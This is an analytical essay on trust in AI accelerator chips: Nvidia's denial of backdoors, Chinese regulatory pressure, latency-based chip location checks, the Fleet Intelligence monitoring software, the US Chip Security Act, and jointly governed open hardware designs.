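Nvidia's argument is convincing for an off-switch that responds to remote commands, since a thief with the right key could stop a whole country's accelerators. It doesn't apply to a limit that the factory sets permanently with fuses, because such a limit doesn't use remote commands or keys. The Chinese regulator made a similar distinction in its statement, complaining about backdoors and remote shutdown but not about the H20's slow arithmetic, which Nvidia had disclosed.

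Location checks are somewhere in between. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that these checks would make the chips less secure. Transformer replies that the usual method needs neither a backdoor nor an off-switch. Any code that answers outside messages can contain mistakes, but a mistake in code that only reports a location should do less harm than one in code that can stop the chip.

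A buyer who believes Nvidia's denial could still worry about future firmware. The cards run firmware that only Nvidia can sign, and a US law could require Nvidia to add a limit in the next release. Owners could refuse to install that release, but they would then miss its security fixes. They also can't check the firmware already on their cards by reading its source code, because Nvidia keeps the code secret.

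### Did distrust stop the sales?

A summons isn't a penalty under Chinese law, but it can come before a formal security review. Geopolitechs points to the American memory maker Micron, which failed such a review in May 2023. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became very cautious about dealing with it.

Chinese companies still appeared to want Nvidia's chips after the H20 dispute. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the Trump administration approved 879,000 Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs for Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that applicants had asked to ship. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The 3.4 million may overstate demand, because applicants who expect a partial refusal have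 reason to ask for more than they need.

Hardly any of the approved chips seem to have arrived. Outlook India cites a Reuters report from May that about ten companies had permission to buy the H200 but had received none. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

In August 2026, Nvidia said its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard. But Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Both figures can be correct if most of those chips went into gaming computers and workstations.

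Smuggling is further evidence of demand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had brought computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he said the company hadn't knowingly diverted any (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. Buyers of smuggled accelerators can't expect Nvidia to repair them, and the possibility of a hidden off-switch evidently doesn't deter them.

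The companies' own distrust therefore probably explains little of the fall in sales. Washington's conditions, such as the 25% fee and the volume limits, explain some of it. The Chinese government's attitude may explain more, but the government's motives are hard to separate from one another.

China wants its own chip industry, so its government would discourage purchases of the H20 and H200 whether or not it feared a backdoor. Investors were already funding that industry. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that shares in the AI chipmaker Cambricon had risen 144% in a year, and that Moore Threads, which designs GPUs, raised 8 billion yuan ($1.13 billion) when it went public in Shanghai in December 2025. Transformer mentions reported plans to triple China's output of AI chips in 2026.

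The timing of the summons fits either motive. It came less than three months after Cotton's bill and weeks after Washington decided to let the H20 back into China. American officials had also given Beijing an industrial reason to object. According to Geopolitechs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 wasn't advanced and that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. Chinese scepticism about the chip then rose sharply.

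A foreign vendor could test China's motives by offering it an accelerator that Chinese engineers could inspect fully. The government would probably relax its warnings if it mainly feared hidden controls, but keep them if it mainly wanted to protect Huawei and Cambricon. No vendor has made such an offer, so the evidence doesn't show which motive is stronger.

The motives also reinforce each other, because fear of foreign control is a reason to build a domestic industry. In April 2025 the US government cut off new H20s with a letter to Nvidia about licences, which showed that it could exert control without a backdoor. A company that depends on foreign chips for repairs and expansion is exposed to such decisions even if none of its chips has a backdoor.

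Distrust extends beyond China. CSIS compares the chip debate to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worried about American control through the aircraft's software. The comparison is loose because rising costs also played a part. But these governments are friendly to the United States, and none was trying to protect a domestic company like Huawei.

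### How a server can tell where a chip is

The location check that alarmed Chinese officials can work without GPS, whose signals don't get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that proves its identity, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after a time $t$ sets an upper limit on the distance $d$:

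$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the 2 accounts for the round trip. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from the chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because that round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds.

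Real replies take longer because light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables don't run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 3 milliseconds, the distance limit would grow by 450 kilometres. Chips therefore look farther away than they are, so landmarks must be fairly close to the data centres they are used to check.

CSIS reports the objection that a smuggler could fool the location check with proxies or artificial delays. These can only delay the reply, so they can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia, though they could cause false alarms by making a correctly located chip look distant. A better attack would be to extract the chip's key and let a computer near the landmark answer in its place. TEE.fail showed that a signed statement from a different machine could pass one of Nvidia's identity checks, so this attack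 is plausible.

The check would be cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that the network would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. According to Transformer, a demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, which might avoid much of that expense.

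A chip's location doesn't reveal who uses it. An accelerator in Singapore could be running jobs for an American university or, over the internet, for a Chinese military contractor. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, but it may also be switched off or in a data centre that its operator keeps off the internet.

A regulator could require a chip to slow down whenever it fails to answer a location check. The check would then act as a throttle that needs regular permission to stay off, and an owner would have good reason to fear it. The same signed firmware could run the check with or without the slowdown, so a buyer who accepts a harmless check has to trust that no later update will add the slowdown.

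### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia presented optional software that customers install on their servers to monitor their GPUs, including where they are. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the program was open source and couldn't disable a GPU or change how it runs. Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to install it.

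The program, now called Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says that it collects data from the GPUs and sends the data to an Nvidia cloud service. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, it also uses signed statements to confirm that the hardware is genuine. On GPUs without such statements, such as the H100, an owner could presumably more easily alter the open-source program to send a false report.

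Nvidia then made it harder to decline. In early November 2026, press reports said that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that partners get preferred access to scarce chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts chip exports to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

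On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialize in AI to use the Fleet Intelligence tool, so that US officials can audit which chips the providers have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia would also visit customers' sites after delivery. Site visits also have weaknesses. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes a US criminal case in which prosecutors allege that smugglers set up replica servers to deceive inspectors.

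The announcement doesn't contradict the denial in Nvidia's 2025 post, because Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's server and can't switch a GPU off. But in that post Nvidia defended monitoring software as optional and under the user's control, and it is no longer optional for these customers.

The company hasn't disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to a provider that refuses. Like IBM's contracts, that threat wouldn't affect a buyer of smuggled chips.

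### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act became milder on its way through Congress. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version by 42 votes to 0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version didn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown and let them comply through existing security practices. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports the bill, says the version also barred the required mechanisms from affecting how the chips function.

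The Senate put its version of the act into the annual defence bill. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, the White House was discussing the chip measures with lawmakers in November but hadn't endorsed them, and Beijing had repeatedly denounced them. By 4 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the act in the final package, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland. Congress had not yet released or passed the package. The act would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

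If the final text keeps the House committee's rule on chip functions, the act couldn't be used to impose a throttle. The bill that China's regulator cited in 2025 would then forbid part of what the regulator feared. A suspicious buyer might be only partly reassured, since a later Congress could repeal the rule.

### Open designs under joint control

The best answer to distrust is a chip whose controls the buyer can examine and help govern. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose this for FlexHEG, a design in which a second processor monitors the accelerator. They want the security design to be open so that every government can check it for hidden functions. They also want rule changes to require signatures from an agreed group, so that no vendor or state could impose a new limit alone.

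If ten governments each hold a key and the chip accepts a change only when $k$ of them sign, any $k$ governments can change the rules, and any $11-k$ can block a change by refusing to sign.

| Signatures required | Governments that can impose a change | Governments that can block one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

If only six of the ten countries had to sign, six allies could slow the other four countries' chips. Requiring all ten signatures would let any country refuse a limit on its own chips, but it would also let any country delay an urgent security fix.

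With usage allowances, the danger is instead that governments withhold their signatures, because a chip that needs regular licences stops working without them. The last column then shows how many governments it takes to shut the chips down. If licences needed all ten signatures, a single hostile government could switch off everyone's accelerators by refusing to sign. If they needed only two, a buyer with one reliable ally would be safe, but the two could also license as much computation as they liked. Buyers have least to fear from a fixed limit that needs no renewal, but regulators can't adjust such a limit later.

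If Nvidia could still sign ordinary firmware with its own key alone, a US court or agency could order it to bypass the joint system. To prevent that, the hardware would have to refuse any release that lacked the group's signatures, including routine bug fixes, so Nvidia would need foreign governments' consent to repair its own product.

An open design also doesn't prove that the delivered chip matches it. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample, which would work best against a backdoor built into every chip, because one careful examination might reveal it. But a vendor under government pressure could alter only the chips going to a particular customer. Even if inspectors recognized every altered chip they opened, a 95% chance of finding at least one would require destroying 299 chips if one in a hundred had a backdoor, and 2,995 if one in a thousand did. At $25,000 per accelerator, that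 is about $7.5 million or $75 million. A large state could afford this and has laboratories that might do the work, but most other buyers would have to trust someone else's inspectors. Inspectors would need to check the accelerator itself as well as the security processor, and Nvidia is unlikely to publish its full design where Huawei could read it.

Even a buyer satisfied on both points needs a reason to choose a limited chip over an unlimited one made at home. Let a foreign accelerator at full speed count as 1. A throttle holds it to a share $r$ of that, the buyer sees a chance $p$ of losing the use of it, and a domestic chip at the same price has speed $s$. The foreign chip is the better purchase only if

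$$r(1-p) > s$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a domestic chip is 40% as fast as an unthrottled foreign one. A foreign chip throttled to half speed then looks slightly better, but a 20% chance of losing it removes the advantage, since 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Joint control can reduce $p$, the chance of loss, but it can't change $s$, the domestic chip's relative speed, which China is spending heavily to raise. Transformer quotes the historian Chris Miller's view that Nvidia's Blackwell chips are far better than anything China can make, so for now a shortage of domestic chips could still push buyers towards limited foreign ones.

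Once that gap closes, the remaining reason to accept a limit is that rivals accept it too. China might slow its accelerators if the United States verifiably slowed its own under a treaty covering both countries' chip factories. But China could then build the agreed security processor into its own chips and would not need to buy American ones, so American inspectors would have to decide whether to trust a finished chip from Huawei.
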